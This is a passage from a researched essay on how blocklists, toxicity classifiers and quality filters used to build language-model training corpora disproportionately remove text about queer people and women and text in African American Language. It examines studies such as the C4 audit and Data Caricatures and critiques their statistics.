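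In C4, the identity terms with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with blocklist removal were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual", ahead of the terms for race and ethnicity. The presence of "heterosexual" suggests that the blocklist mostly catches sexual subject matter. *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons* (Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh, 2022) supports this reading. It compared twelve lists of offensive words with 115 words that describe queer people, and found that C4's list contained 5 of the 28 pejorative words and none of the 87 neutral ones. The blocklist therefore removes a page that mentions lesbians only if the page also contains a listed term.

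Some of the other lists do include neutral words. One from Carnegie Mellon University has 14 of the 87, and across the twelve lists "gay" and "queer" appear more often than "whores". The 2021 paper *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* gives two examples of sentences that such lists catch in news text. One is about whether gays and lesbians lack political power, and the other calls gay people disgusting perverts. A developer who used such a list to remove the second sentence would also lose the first.

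Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample was apparently 50 documents per word, so the true shares could plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

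Most of the removed documents in both samples were offensive or sexual, and a good many were presumably pornography. Keeping them would have increased mentions of lesbians but also taught the model to associate the word "lesbian" with pornography. The blocklist therefore probably improved the average portrayal of lesbians in C4, but it also removed a substantial amount of ordinary writing about them.

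The figures for dialect are more lopsided. Using the dialect classifier, Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to its most probable variety of English and compared removal rates:

| Most probable variety | Share of documents the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Part of this gap may come from how the classifier identifies African American English. It learned its categories from tweets, and some of the words that mark a tweet as African American English, such as "ass" and a reclaimed form of the n-word, also count as obscene under a blocklist. A document that contains them is therefore more likely both to receive that label and to be deleted. These documents are still deleted, but the 42% may not apply to African American English without swearing.

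The blocklist also can't be the main reason that AAL is scarce in C4. AAL was the most probable variety in only 0.07% of the documents left after filtering, or about 256,000. If the blocklist removed 42% of such documents, there were about 440,000 before it was applied, which is still only 0.11% of the corpus. C4's strict test for English may have removed more, since *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) notes that common language-identification tools are more likely to mistake AAL for another language.

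T5's developers built its English vocabulary from the filtered text, so the model has no token for "sex" and its tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all. They point out that hateful writing often contains no listed word, as with the opinion piece about the library.

### How toxicity classifiers learn to flag identity and dialect

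A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage, so in principle it could tell an insult from a neutral mention. Developers train it on examples people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and it learns whatever features best predict those labels. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this goes wrong.

Sampling bias is one reason toxicity classifiers flag harmless comments that mention minority identities. Abusive comments often target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in the toxic training examples. If 60 of the 100 training comments that contain "gay" are abusive, a classifier can reduce its errors by raising the toxicity score of any comment with that word, including one from a man who mentions that he is gay.

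The other is annotation bias. The people who label the examples are often unfamiliar with AAL and mistake it for abuse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reports that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. In AAL the two sentences mean the same thing, and neither is an insult.

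Sap and colleagues then trained classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. In the smaller collection, the classifier marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAL tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English. In the larger collection, the classifier marked 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. These figures may understate the problem because they count a tweet as inoffensive only if the annotators labelled it that way. If the annotators wrongly labelled an AAL tweet offensive and the classifier did too, the result counts as correct.

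Overall accuracy does not reveal any of this. On the smaller collection, the classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of AAL tweets and 87.5% of White-aligned ones, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better on AAL. But the collection's makers had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database, and 77% of the collection was labeled "offensive". A classifier that calls nearly every AAL tweet offensive will usually be right on data like that. On ordinary web pages, where most writing is inoffensive, labeling nearly all AAL offensive would produce many false positives.

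The bias also appeared when Sap and colleagues used self-reported race instead of guessing it from dialect. Among tweets from 4,132 survey participants, those by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive as those by White participants. The researchers state but don't test the assumption behind this comparison, that Black and White users write equally offensive tweets on average.

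Better instructions seem to make annotators less likely to label AAL tweets offensive. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone, and told some of them the tweet's probable dialect or its author's probable race. Without this information, workers said 42.5% of AAL tweets could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the probable dialect and to 30.1% when they were told the author's probable race. Some of the change might come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were White.

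Filters can also mistake reclaimed slurs for insults. A gay man may call himself a "queen" and a lesbian may call herself a "dyke", but the same words could be insults from a stranger, and a filter usually has no information about who wrote the text. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) found that harmful-speech detectors performed worst on text written by the communities these tools should protect.

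Xu and colleagues used biased toxicity labels to make GPT-2's output less toxic. They tried several methods and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, the ratio of perplexity on African American Language to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400 at the strongest setting.

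These experiments changed a finished model, so they don't directly measure the effect of filtering its pretraining corpus. The method closest to filtering was further training on only harmless comments, and like the others, it raised perplexity more on AAL and identity mentions than on White-aligned English. A pretraining filter that relies on similar labels would probably remove the same kinds of text, though the damage also depends on how much the developer deletes.

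### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. They identified people through Wikidata, which let them compare men with women, and people they call Western with people they call post-colonial. The post-colonial group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in the West, such as African Americans. The study has no category for sexuality.

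Of the seven filters, two were word lists, three were toxicity classifiers, and two were quality filters, which score a page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia or OpenWebText. For each group, the table shows the share of sentences naming it that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
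| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed sentences about women at a higher rate than sentences about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that this is always the case, but there are two exceptions. The HateBase list removed more sentences about post-colonial men than about Western women. Perspective removed sentences about post-colonial women at the same rate as sentences about both groups of men, though it flagged only 459 sentences in total, too few to support firm conclusions about any group.

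They also conclude that filtering makes vulnerable groups more underrepresented. For women this holds for the filters that target harmful text, though the effect is small. Women were 21.5% of the people named in the samples before filtering, and C4's word list would reduce this to about 21.2%. The OpenWebText filter would raise it to about 24.7%, a change about ten times as large in the other direction. (C4 deletes whole documents instead of sentences, so its actual effect on women's share could be larger.)

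For post-colonial people, the table doesn't support the conclusion. C4's word list removed sentences about Westerners more often than sentences about post-colonial people, for both men and women, so it slightly raised the post-colonial share. Among women, five of the seven filters removed more sentences about Westerners. Among men, two filters removed more sentences about Westerners, three removed more about post-colonial men, and two were tied. Only the HateBase list removed more sentences about post-colonial people for both sexes.

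Both this finding and the C4 audit's can be true. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted sentences about people who have Wikidata entries, and most of those sentences are probably in edited English. Dodge and colleagues examined the variety of English a text was written in. A filter could treat articles about Black senators fairly and still delete a large share of what Black bloggers write.

Pornography seems to explain much of the gap between men and women. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was "pornographic actor", which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered samples. Among post-colonial women, "model" also ranked higher in the removed text than in the unfiltered samples. The filters would flag both a pornographic advertisement and an interview about working conditions in the industry, so whether these removals count as damage depends on the sentences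 removed.

Word lists also catch a lot of text by accident. The most frequent match for C4's list was "dick", which must include uses of the name Dick. HateBase's most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A list intended for hate speech could therefore remove sentences from a history of slavery or a biography that mentions a marriage.

The classifiers often flagged different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check, a tool that the builders of the Pile used, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who chooses one over the other is therefore choosing which text to remove, probably without knowing it.

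### Mentions of transgender people

A later study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), also covered transgender people. It ran four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. One of them, C4's word list, flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They excluded another 257,210 sentences from the same documents, which passed all four filters. These high rates therefore don't mean that the list would delete three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people.

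This choice could even reverse the comparison. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 sentences about each group, the four filters together might flag 1,000 cisgender sentences and 100 transgender sentences, with the word list accounting for 485 and 77 of these. Among flagged sentences, the word list's rates would be 48.5% and 77%, much as in the study. Among all sentences, they would be 4.85% and 0.77%, so the list would remove cisgender mentions about six times as often.

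There is no evidence that the real numbers look like this. The same calculation gave 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men, and the earlier study also found a higher figure for women when it counted all sentences. But no such check exists for transgender people. Dodge and colleagues searched all of C4 for "trans" and "transgender", but the terms they single out as most affected are all about sexual orientation.

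The other three filters didn't flag transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. HateBase flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender mentions, Dolma's classifier flagged 20.5% and 23.0%, and HateBERT flagged about 0.1% of each. The study's statement that systems overflag transgender people therefore applies to one of the four pretraining filters. It also applies to all three guardrails in the study, which are models that screen a trained chatbot's conversations.

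The same study reports that C4's list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. The 99.3% rate could come from many near-copies of a few pages, such as advertisements for adult sites. Stranisci and colleagues don't describe removing duplicates, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the list flags mentions of Central Americans in general.

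Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. One flagged sentence described a film character as a drag queen modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera, and it's hard to see how removing it would improve a model.

Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% isn't a general error rate for the filters. The students also had generous standards. They kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad that a developer might reasonably delete, and one of them explained that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The two students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but their agreement can't show what transgender or Central American readers would have wanted.

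### Why developers filter anyway

The raw web contains a lot of pornography and hate speech, and a model trained on it learns to write both. This happens even with small corpora that developers assemble by hand. In BabyLM, an annual competition, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words, including text suitable for children. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that models trained on the competition's corpus produced hate speech, and that the corpus contained racist and sexualised text. The organisers released a cleaned version. Such cleaning matters particularly to people of colour and queer people, who are often the targets of hate speech.

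Filtering can also make a model less capable. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), Longpre and colleagues trained models on differently filtered text. According to Stranisci and colleagues, filtering reduced unsafe output but worsened performance on benchmarks. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that the filtered models were worse at recognising toxic text. This makes sense because a model that has rarely seen a slur has little basis for recognising it. Such a model would be less useful to a platform trying to protect its queer users from harassment.

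Meta gave similar reasons for leaving toxic text in the training data of Llama 2, its 2023 model. In its report on the model, Meta argued that unfiltered data would make Llama 2 more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and that cleaning the data too thoroughly could accidentally erase demographic groups. Meta also expected to need fewer examples when it later trained the model to behave safely.

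Keeping most of the toxic text in the training data leaves post-training to stop the model from producing the abuse it has learned. This works only if post-training is reliable, and people can download Llama 2's pretrained version, which hasn't had that training. Safety training may also not target subtler associations the model has learned, such as one between lesbians and pornography. Keeping that text seems defensible for a developer who releases only a finished assistant, but the case for removing it is stronger when the pretrained model will be public or when children will use the model.

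Neither position requires a rule as crude as C4's. A developer can delete single sentences instead of whole pages, as Soldaini and colleagues did for Dolma, or set a filter's threshold high enough that it removes only extreme text. Developers still use word lists partly because they take little compute. Zhou, in *Negative words can be harmful*, notes that they are convenient for checking trillions of tokens, but calls C4's list outdated and urges people to stop using it.

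### What newer open corpora do

Some developers still filter with word lists. *Fietje* (2024), a report on a Dutch model, describes removing every document that contained any word on a list. The list includes "flikker", a slur for gay men, so the filter would remove a newspaper report about homophobic abuse that quoted the slur. It also includes "pleuritis", a Dutch swear word that is also the name of an inflammation around the lungs. The developers acknowledge that the list is strict and plan to refine it. *From Data to Device* (July 2026), a German project, removes profane text with word lists and also uses a blocklist of web addresses that covers adult sites.

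Blocklists of web addresses, like those of Olmo 3 and CuraWeb, avoid deleting a medical page over one word, but they could still remove a queer site that somebody has wrongly classed as adult. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't include address blocklists among their seven filters, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

Other projects rely on classifiers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reuses the two that Soldaini and colleagues trained for Dolma, along with any biases they have. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual model, removes the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. A fixed percentage is simple to apply, but it removes the same share of a collection regardless of how toxic the collection is. If fewer than 5% of the documents are clearly toxic, the filter also removes borderline ones, which is where neutral mentions of minorities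 are most likely to be.

*Tucano 2 Cool*, for Portuguese, and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, for Hindi, are two 2026 projects that set toxic documents aside instead of deleting them. The Hindi project excluded 498,892 of its 83.6 million documents (0.6%) and published them as a separate part of the corpus. These documents contain 1.7% of the tokens, so the filter tended to remove longer ones, as in C4. Anyone who reads Hindi can now check how many of them are abuse and how many are ordinary writing by or about the people the abuse targets.

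## How much African American Language survives quality filtering?

Quality filters often remove far more text than word lists or toxicity classifiers do, as they did in Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison. African American Language (AAL) is scarce in every open corpus that researchers have checked for it, and scarcest in a corpus with an unusually strict quality filter. It's less clear how much of this scarcity the filters cause, because a lot of AAL never appears on the web and the software used to count it makes many mistakes.

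### How a quality classifier learns

To train a quality classifier, a developer collects a set of texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, and a set of random web pages. The classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, then scores each new page by how closely it resembles the first set.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, following OpenAI's description. Their good pile had 80 million words each from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3, and their random pile had 240 million words from Common Crawl. The classifier is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word and pair of words and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

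P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ))

Here xⱼ measures how often word or pair j occurs on the page, wⱼ is its weight, and b is a constant. The replica classified 91.7% of new texts correctly.

The classifier gives a word a positive weight if it is more common in the reference texts, such as encyclopedias and newspapers, than in random web pages, and a negative weight if it is less common. "President" might therefore raise a page's score and "gonna" might lower it. Because nothing in this procedure defines good writing, the classifier learns topic and register (how formal the writing is) along with whatever separates ordinary prose from junk. Even a well-written page in African American Language (AAL) is likely to score badly, because AAL is rare in the reference texts.

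Some developers instead train a small language model on Wikipedia and remove the pages it predicts poorly (those with high perplexity). According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), this kind of filter mainly keeps neutral, semi-formal Standard American English written in the third person.

### Student newspapers

To find out whose writing GPT-3's filter would keep, Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in 1,410 American high school newspapers. They could link each school to census data about its area.

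Topic had a large effect on quality scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and pieces about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A blogger's first-person post about a domestic topic, such as her water heater, would therefore probably score lower than an opinion piece about a library.

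The effects of wealth, education and location were smaller. This table converts the results of a regression on 968 schools into changes in a school's average score, with the other characteristics held constant:

| Difference between schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population 10 points higher | −0.7 points |
| Share of local adults with a degree 10 points higher | +0.6 points |
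| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

The differences are each modest, but they add up for a small school in a poor rural area. Together, the characteristics in the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

In an appendix, Gururangan and colleagues also added the racial makeup of each school's students to the regression and found no significant effect for the share of Black or Hispanic students. Scores were 0.8 points higher for each 10-point increase in the share of Asian students. They left out Native American and Pacific Islander students because the data were too uneven and geographically concentrated.

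This is weak evidence that the filter treats Black and Hispanic students equally. The regression compares schools in areas with similar home values and education, so if Black students more often attend schools in poorer areas, it attributes some of their disadvantage to wealth. The data also describe whole schools, not the students who wrote the articles. Student journalists probably write mostly in edited English, so the experiment barely tests what the filter does to AAL.

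The scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam depended much more on the essay question than on the examiners' grade, and essays about advertising scored far higher than essays about travelling in groups. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than the self-published novels in BookCorpus.

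### Personal and company websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested six quality filters and four language filters on 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl. Every site had an "about" page, from which software extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location. The filters then scored another page from the same site.

Lucy and colleagues chose not to measure race or gender, because people seldom state them on such pages and guessing would produce errors. The study therefore can't show whether filters remove more text by Black or queer people, though the researchers found about 21 sites whose owners mainly used neopronouns, such as "xe". It does show how much the filtering depends on the developer's choice of reference text.

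If a filter keeps only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, and occupation makes no difference, it should keep about 10% of each occupation's pages. A classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to kept 43% of game developers' pages, and one trained on Wikipedia kept 31% of composers' pages. When Lucy and colleagues instead removed the lowest-scoring 10%, the Reddit-based classifier removed 31% of home inspectors' pages, and the Wikipedia-based one removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma".

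Sites about blogging passed the language filters easily and did well on simple rules about length and repetition. They did worse on three of the quality classifiers, one of which put 21% of them in the bottom tenth. Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages under nearly every filter, so this wasn't a general bias against individuals. Company pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many were lists of products.

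The language filters had a geographic bias. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but were misclassified because they contained names of local people and places. The true gap may be larger, because the study included only pages that had already scored above 0.5 for English on another filter. Any AAL page that this first filter misclassified as non-English would also be missing from the study.

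### AAL in twelve open corpora

The broadest count of AAL comes from Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, who examined 12 mostly English corpora. They labelled documents as AAL in the same way as the C4 audit, with the same dialect classifier. For the largest corpora they used samples. These are most of their results:

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
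| FineWeb-Edu | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| OpenWebText | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| C4 | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| RefinedWeb | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 684,099 | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu contains the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as highly educational. Its share of AAL is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, which suggests that a strict filter can remove nearly all of the little AAL a corpus contains. Such a filter would also remove most casual conversation in any variety of English, so the drop may not be specific to AAL.

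RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection meant for testing filters, had the highest share of African American Language (AAL), but the classifier still labelled fewer than one in 500 of its documents as AAL. Most of the scarcity therefore seems to come from what people publish and what crawlers collect, before any quality filter runs.

Some of these figures are questionable. For RedPajama-v2, dividing the number of AAL documents by the 176 million documents in the sample gives 0.39%, not the published 0.18%. The published figure may be an average across files of different sizes, but Deas and colleagues don't explain the difference. RedPajama's figure also looks too low. C4 is one of its sources, so it should have at least as many AAL documents as C4, unless further processing removed them.

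C4 contains 447,032 AAL documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a drop of 37%. Dodge and colleagues had estimated 42% in their earlier audit. The figures are reasonably close, but both studies used the same dialect classifier, so their agreement doesn't show that the documents really were in AAL.

The blocklist also seems to change which features of AAL appear in the training data. Deas and colleagues used a second classifier to look for 17 grammatical features. Before the blocklist was applied, the most common was the zero copula, the omission of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "He at home". It was much less common afterwards. Some features are more typical of Southern or working-class speakers, so the filter may affect these speakers more than other AAL speakers.

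### What the dialect classifier detects

Blodgett and two colleagues published the dialect classifier in 2016. They trained it on about 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on race and ethnicity. It has four categories of vocabulary: three for words typical of tweets from areas with many Black, Hispanic or White residents, and one for "other". It estimates how much of a new text's vocabulary belongs to each category.

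A method like this picks up topics as well as dialect. One of the example tweets in *How AI Fails* (2025), "Roll Tide Roll!!!", has a White-aligned score of 0.975. It is a cheer for the University of Alabama's football team, which many Black people support, and its grammar isn't specific to White speakers.

Deas and colleagues had three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or language technology read a sample of the C4 texts that the classifier had labelled AAL. They gave judgements on 1,054 texts. The table shows how often they found any identifiable feature of AAL:

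| Classifier's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Share with AAL features, according to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Even in the probability band where the classifier did best, more than half of the texts had no AAL features. The classifier did worst where it gave the highest probabilities. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A real sentence in AAL shares most of its words with other varieties of English, which probably moves its score towards the middle, while a list of rappers' names has few ordinary words to have that effect.

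About 42% of the 60,204 documents in the table, or roughly 25,000, contain AAL when the bands are weighted by size. The table leaves out another 220,000 documents in C4 that the classifier labelled as AAL with a probability below 0.5, which was possible because AAL only had to be the most likely of four categories. If 42% of them also contain AAL, the total is about 118,000 documents, or 0.03% of C4 instead of 0.07%.

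The true share could also be higher than 0.07%. The readers saw only texts the classifier had selected, so their judgements can't show how much AAL it missed. A long page that quotes a conversation in AAL might count as White-aligned because of the prose around it.

These errors also affect comparisons between corpora. If a filter removes lists of rappers' names that were misclassified as AAL, the measured share of AAL falls even though the filter removed no AAL. This could explain part of the thirtyfold gap between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and part of the 37% drop in C4.

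### How sixteen filters score AAL

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly, including language, toxicity and quality filters. They took texts from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier had labelled either AAL or White-aligned with a probability of at least 0.8, and compared each filter's average scores for the two groups. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAL texts lower average scores than texts in White Mainstream English (WME).

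Two problems weaken this result. In C4, the readers found AAL features in fewer than a third of the texts with a probability of 0.8 or more of being AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" texts in the experiment weren't in AAL, and many may have been lists of search terms, which a quality filter is supposed to score badly. The WME texts were also about 50% longer on average than the "AAL" texts, and some quality classifiers give longer texts higher scores.

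Average scores also don't show how much text a filter would delete, because that depends on the threshold. Text from two groups can pass a lenient filter even if their average scores are quite different, while a strict filter can delete much more of one group's text even if the averages are close.

Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference for good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little AAL. Lucy and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They found that a Wikipedia-trained classifier gave high scores to pages about music, so if many of the supposed AAL texts were about hip hop, their topic may have raised their scores.

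In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues avoided the problem of mislabelled texts by using AAL from known sources. They compared transcripts of speech, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Of the 16 filters, 11 scored the transcripts highest and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. AAL grammar therefore doesn't always lead to a very low score, and unconventional spelling and slang probably matter as well. But the experiment didn't include comparable transcripts from WME speakers, so it can't show whether the filters would score those higher than the AAL transcripts.

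A better test would give a filter the same text in both varieties. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used such pairs to study language models, though not filters. In 93.0% of the pairs, the models' next-token predictions were less certain for the AAL version than for the standard one. Tokenizers also split AAL into an average of 0.07 more tokens per word. A filter that removes text that a model predicts poorly would therefore probably remove more AAL, even if the content were identical.

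### Lyrics, advertisements and stereotypes

Some of the remaining AAL poorly reflects how people talk. Deas and colleagues compared the AAL-labelled documents with a large collection of hip hop lyrics. About 12% of the AAL-labelled documents in C4 shared an eight-token sequence with a song, compared with nearly 15% in the version without the blocklist.

Deas and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because their collection doesn't include every song and a change of spelling can hide a match. But eight tokens is only about six words, and an ordinary phrase of that length could appear in both a song and an unrelated blog post, so the true share could also be lower. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but a model that learns AAL mainly from them will have few examples of its use in other settings, such as asking a doctor a question.

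The three readers also thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features probably did not come from a native speaker. Of these, 70% didn't seem to be written by a human. The rest included company advertisements with AAL-like slang, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below", and posts by forum users who exaggerated AAL features.

Readers can be wrong about who wrote a text. In an earlier study, they judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human. The share of C4's AAL that non-native speakers or machines wrote may therefore be below 51%, though it is probably still large.

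The readers judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5% stereotypical or harmful to AAL speakers. The blocklist reduced the amount of AAL, but both shares were higher in the version of C4 without it.

The figure for stereotypes is hard to interpret because the readers hardly ever agreed beyond chance. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

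κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between readers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.747 for whether a text contained AAL features, 0.619 for whether it seemed native, and 0.188 for appropriateness. For stereotypes it was −0.021, so knowing that one reader called a text stereotypical was almost no help in predicting whether another would.

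Deas and colleagues had deliberately left "stereotype" undefined because they wanted the readers' own views. They also calculated agreement on this question from an average of only about 14 texts per pair of readers, so kappa is imprecise. The 24.5% shows that AAL speakers found a substantial amount of the text objectionable, but a developer couldn't use these judgements to decide which texts to remove.

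### Is population share a fair baseline?

Deas and colleagues conclude that African American Language (AAL) is underrepresented in every corpus relative to the US population. Black people are about 14% of Americans, which is 200 times an AAL share of 0.07%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because not all Black Americans speak AAL, and people who do often write in White Mainstream English, which schools and employers expect.

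Suppose half of a corpus comes from the United States, Black Americans write 14% of that half, half of them speak African American Language (AAL), and those speakers use it in one of every 20 public texts. AAL would then make up about 0.18% of the corpus even if no filter removed any of it. That share happens to match the published figure for RedPajama-v2. The proportions are invented, but they show that a share far below 14% doesn't by itself mean that anyone excluded AAL.

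AAL's share of public writing in English would be a fairer baseline for judging filters, but it is difficult to measure with a classifier this unreliable. The amount of natural AAL in the corpus is a better guide to whether a model will understand its users. This includes speech, because people may type or talk to a chatbot much as they would talk to a friend. By that standard, AAL is probably scarce even if the filters are fair, since transcripts of everyday conversation are rare on the web.

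### Other Englishes

There is much less evidence on other varieties of English that people of colour use. Dodge and colleagues classified 0.09% of C4's documents as Hispanic-aligned English and 97.8% as White-aligned. The Hispanic-aligned category comes from census data and tweets, not from a linguist's description of Chicano or Puerto Rican English, so it's unclear whose English it represents. The readers in Deas and colleagues' study checked only texts labelled AAL.

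Yang's study included Chicano English and found that tokenizers usually split it into more tokens than standard American English. But software produced the Chicano texts by applying grammatical rules to standard English. These texts may not resemble what Chicano speakers write, and they can't show how much of that writing a corpus contains.

The dialect classifier has no category for Caribbean or Indigenous Englishes, so it assigns them to other categories. Deas and colleagues' readers found a passage of Hawai'i Creole among the texts labelled AAL. One of the paper's examples of hip hop lyrics, which begins "You go dey hear", appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin. The AAL count may also include some Jamaican or Trinidadian writing, but this method can't count it separately.

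Some Indigenous Englishes raise a further problem because they have no standard spelling. According to *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025), the lightest varieties of Aboriginal English resemble standard Australian English, while the heaviest are close to Kriol, a creole of northern Australia, and mostly unintelligible to speakers of standard English. A classifier would probably label the lightest as standard English, and a language filter might reject the heaviest as foreign. The paper argues that the lack of a standard spelling reflects Indigenous people's right to keep their varieties distinct, and doesn't treat it as a defect.

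Where a corpus does include such a language, the text may come from very few sources. *The University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission* (2026) describes training data for translation into Solomon Islands Pijin, an English-based creole. Nearly all the web text came from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website and used English spellings such as "first" and "change", while people usually write "fas" and "senis". The researchers had to respell the training text to match everyday use. Counting sentences would not have revealed this problem, just as it would not for AAL in advertisements.

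American conventions are also more common than British ones in training corpora. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six corpora. In C4, American forms made up about 75% of the spelling matches and 67% of the vocabulary matches. India, Nigeria and much of the English-speaking Caribbean inherited the less common British conventions. But a British spelling could equally come from London, so these figures are a poor measure of how much of the text was written in Lagos or Kingston.

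### Strict and lenient filters

The evidence is mixed on how much strict filtering improves models, and developers have less reason to accept these losses if it does little. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested looser versions of common English and quality filters and concluded that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found instead that, for German, models trained repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered set did better than models trained once on a larger, less filtered one. Both could be right, because the best filter may depend on how much text and computing power a developer has.

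Standard benchmarks probably wouldn't reveal the harm to AAL speakers. Deas and colleagues note that these benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, and expect the benchmarks to contain little AAL. If so, a developer could remove every AAL document from a corpus without noticeably changing the model's scores, and might even choose a filter that removes them all.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using quality filters to remove bad text at scale rather than to select a tiny set of the best text, which lacks diversity. *The Common Pile v0.1* similarly applied a quality classifier to its web text with an extremely low threshold. A classifier used this way might still score AAL below WME, but it would delete an AAL page only if the page scored about as badly as junk.

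## How often are these groups mentioned, and in what light?

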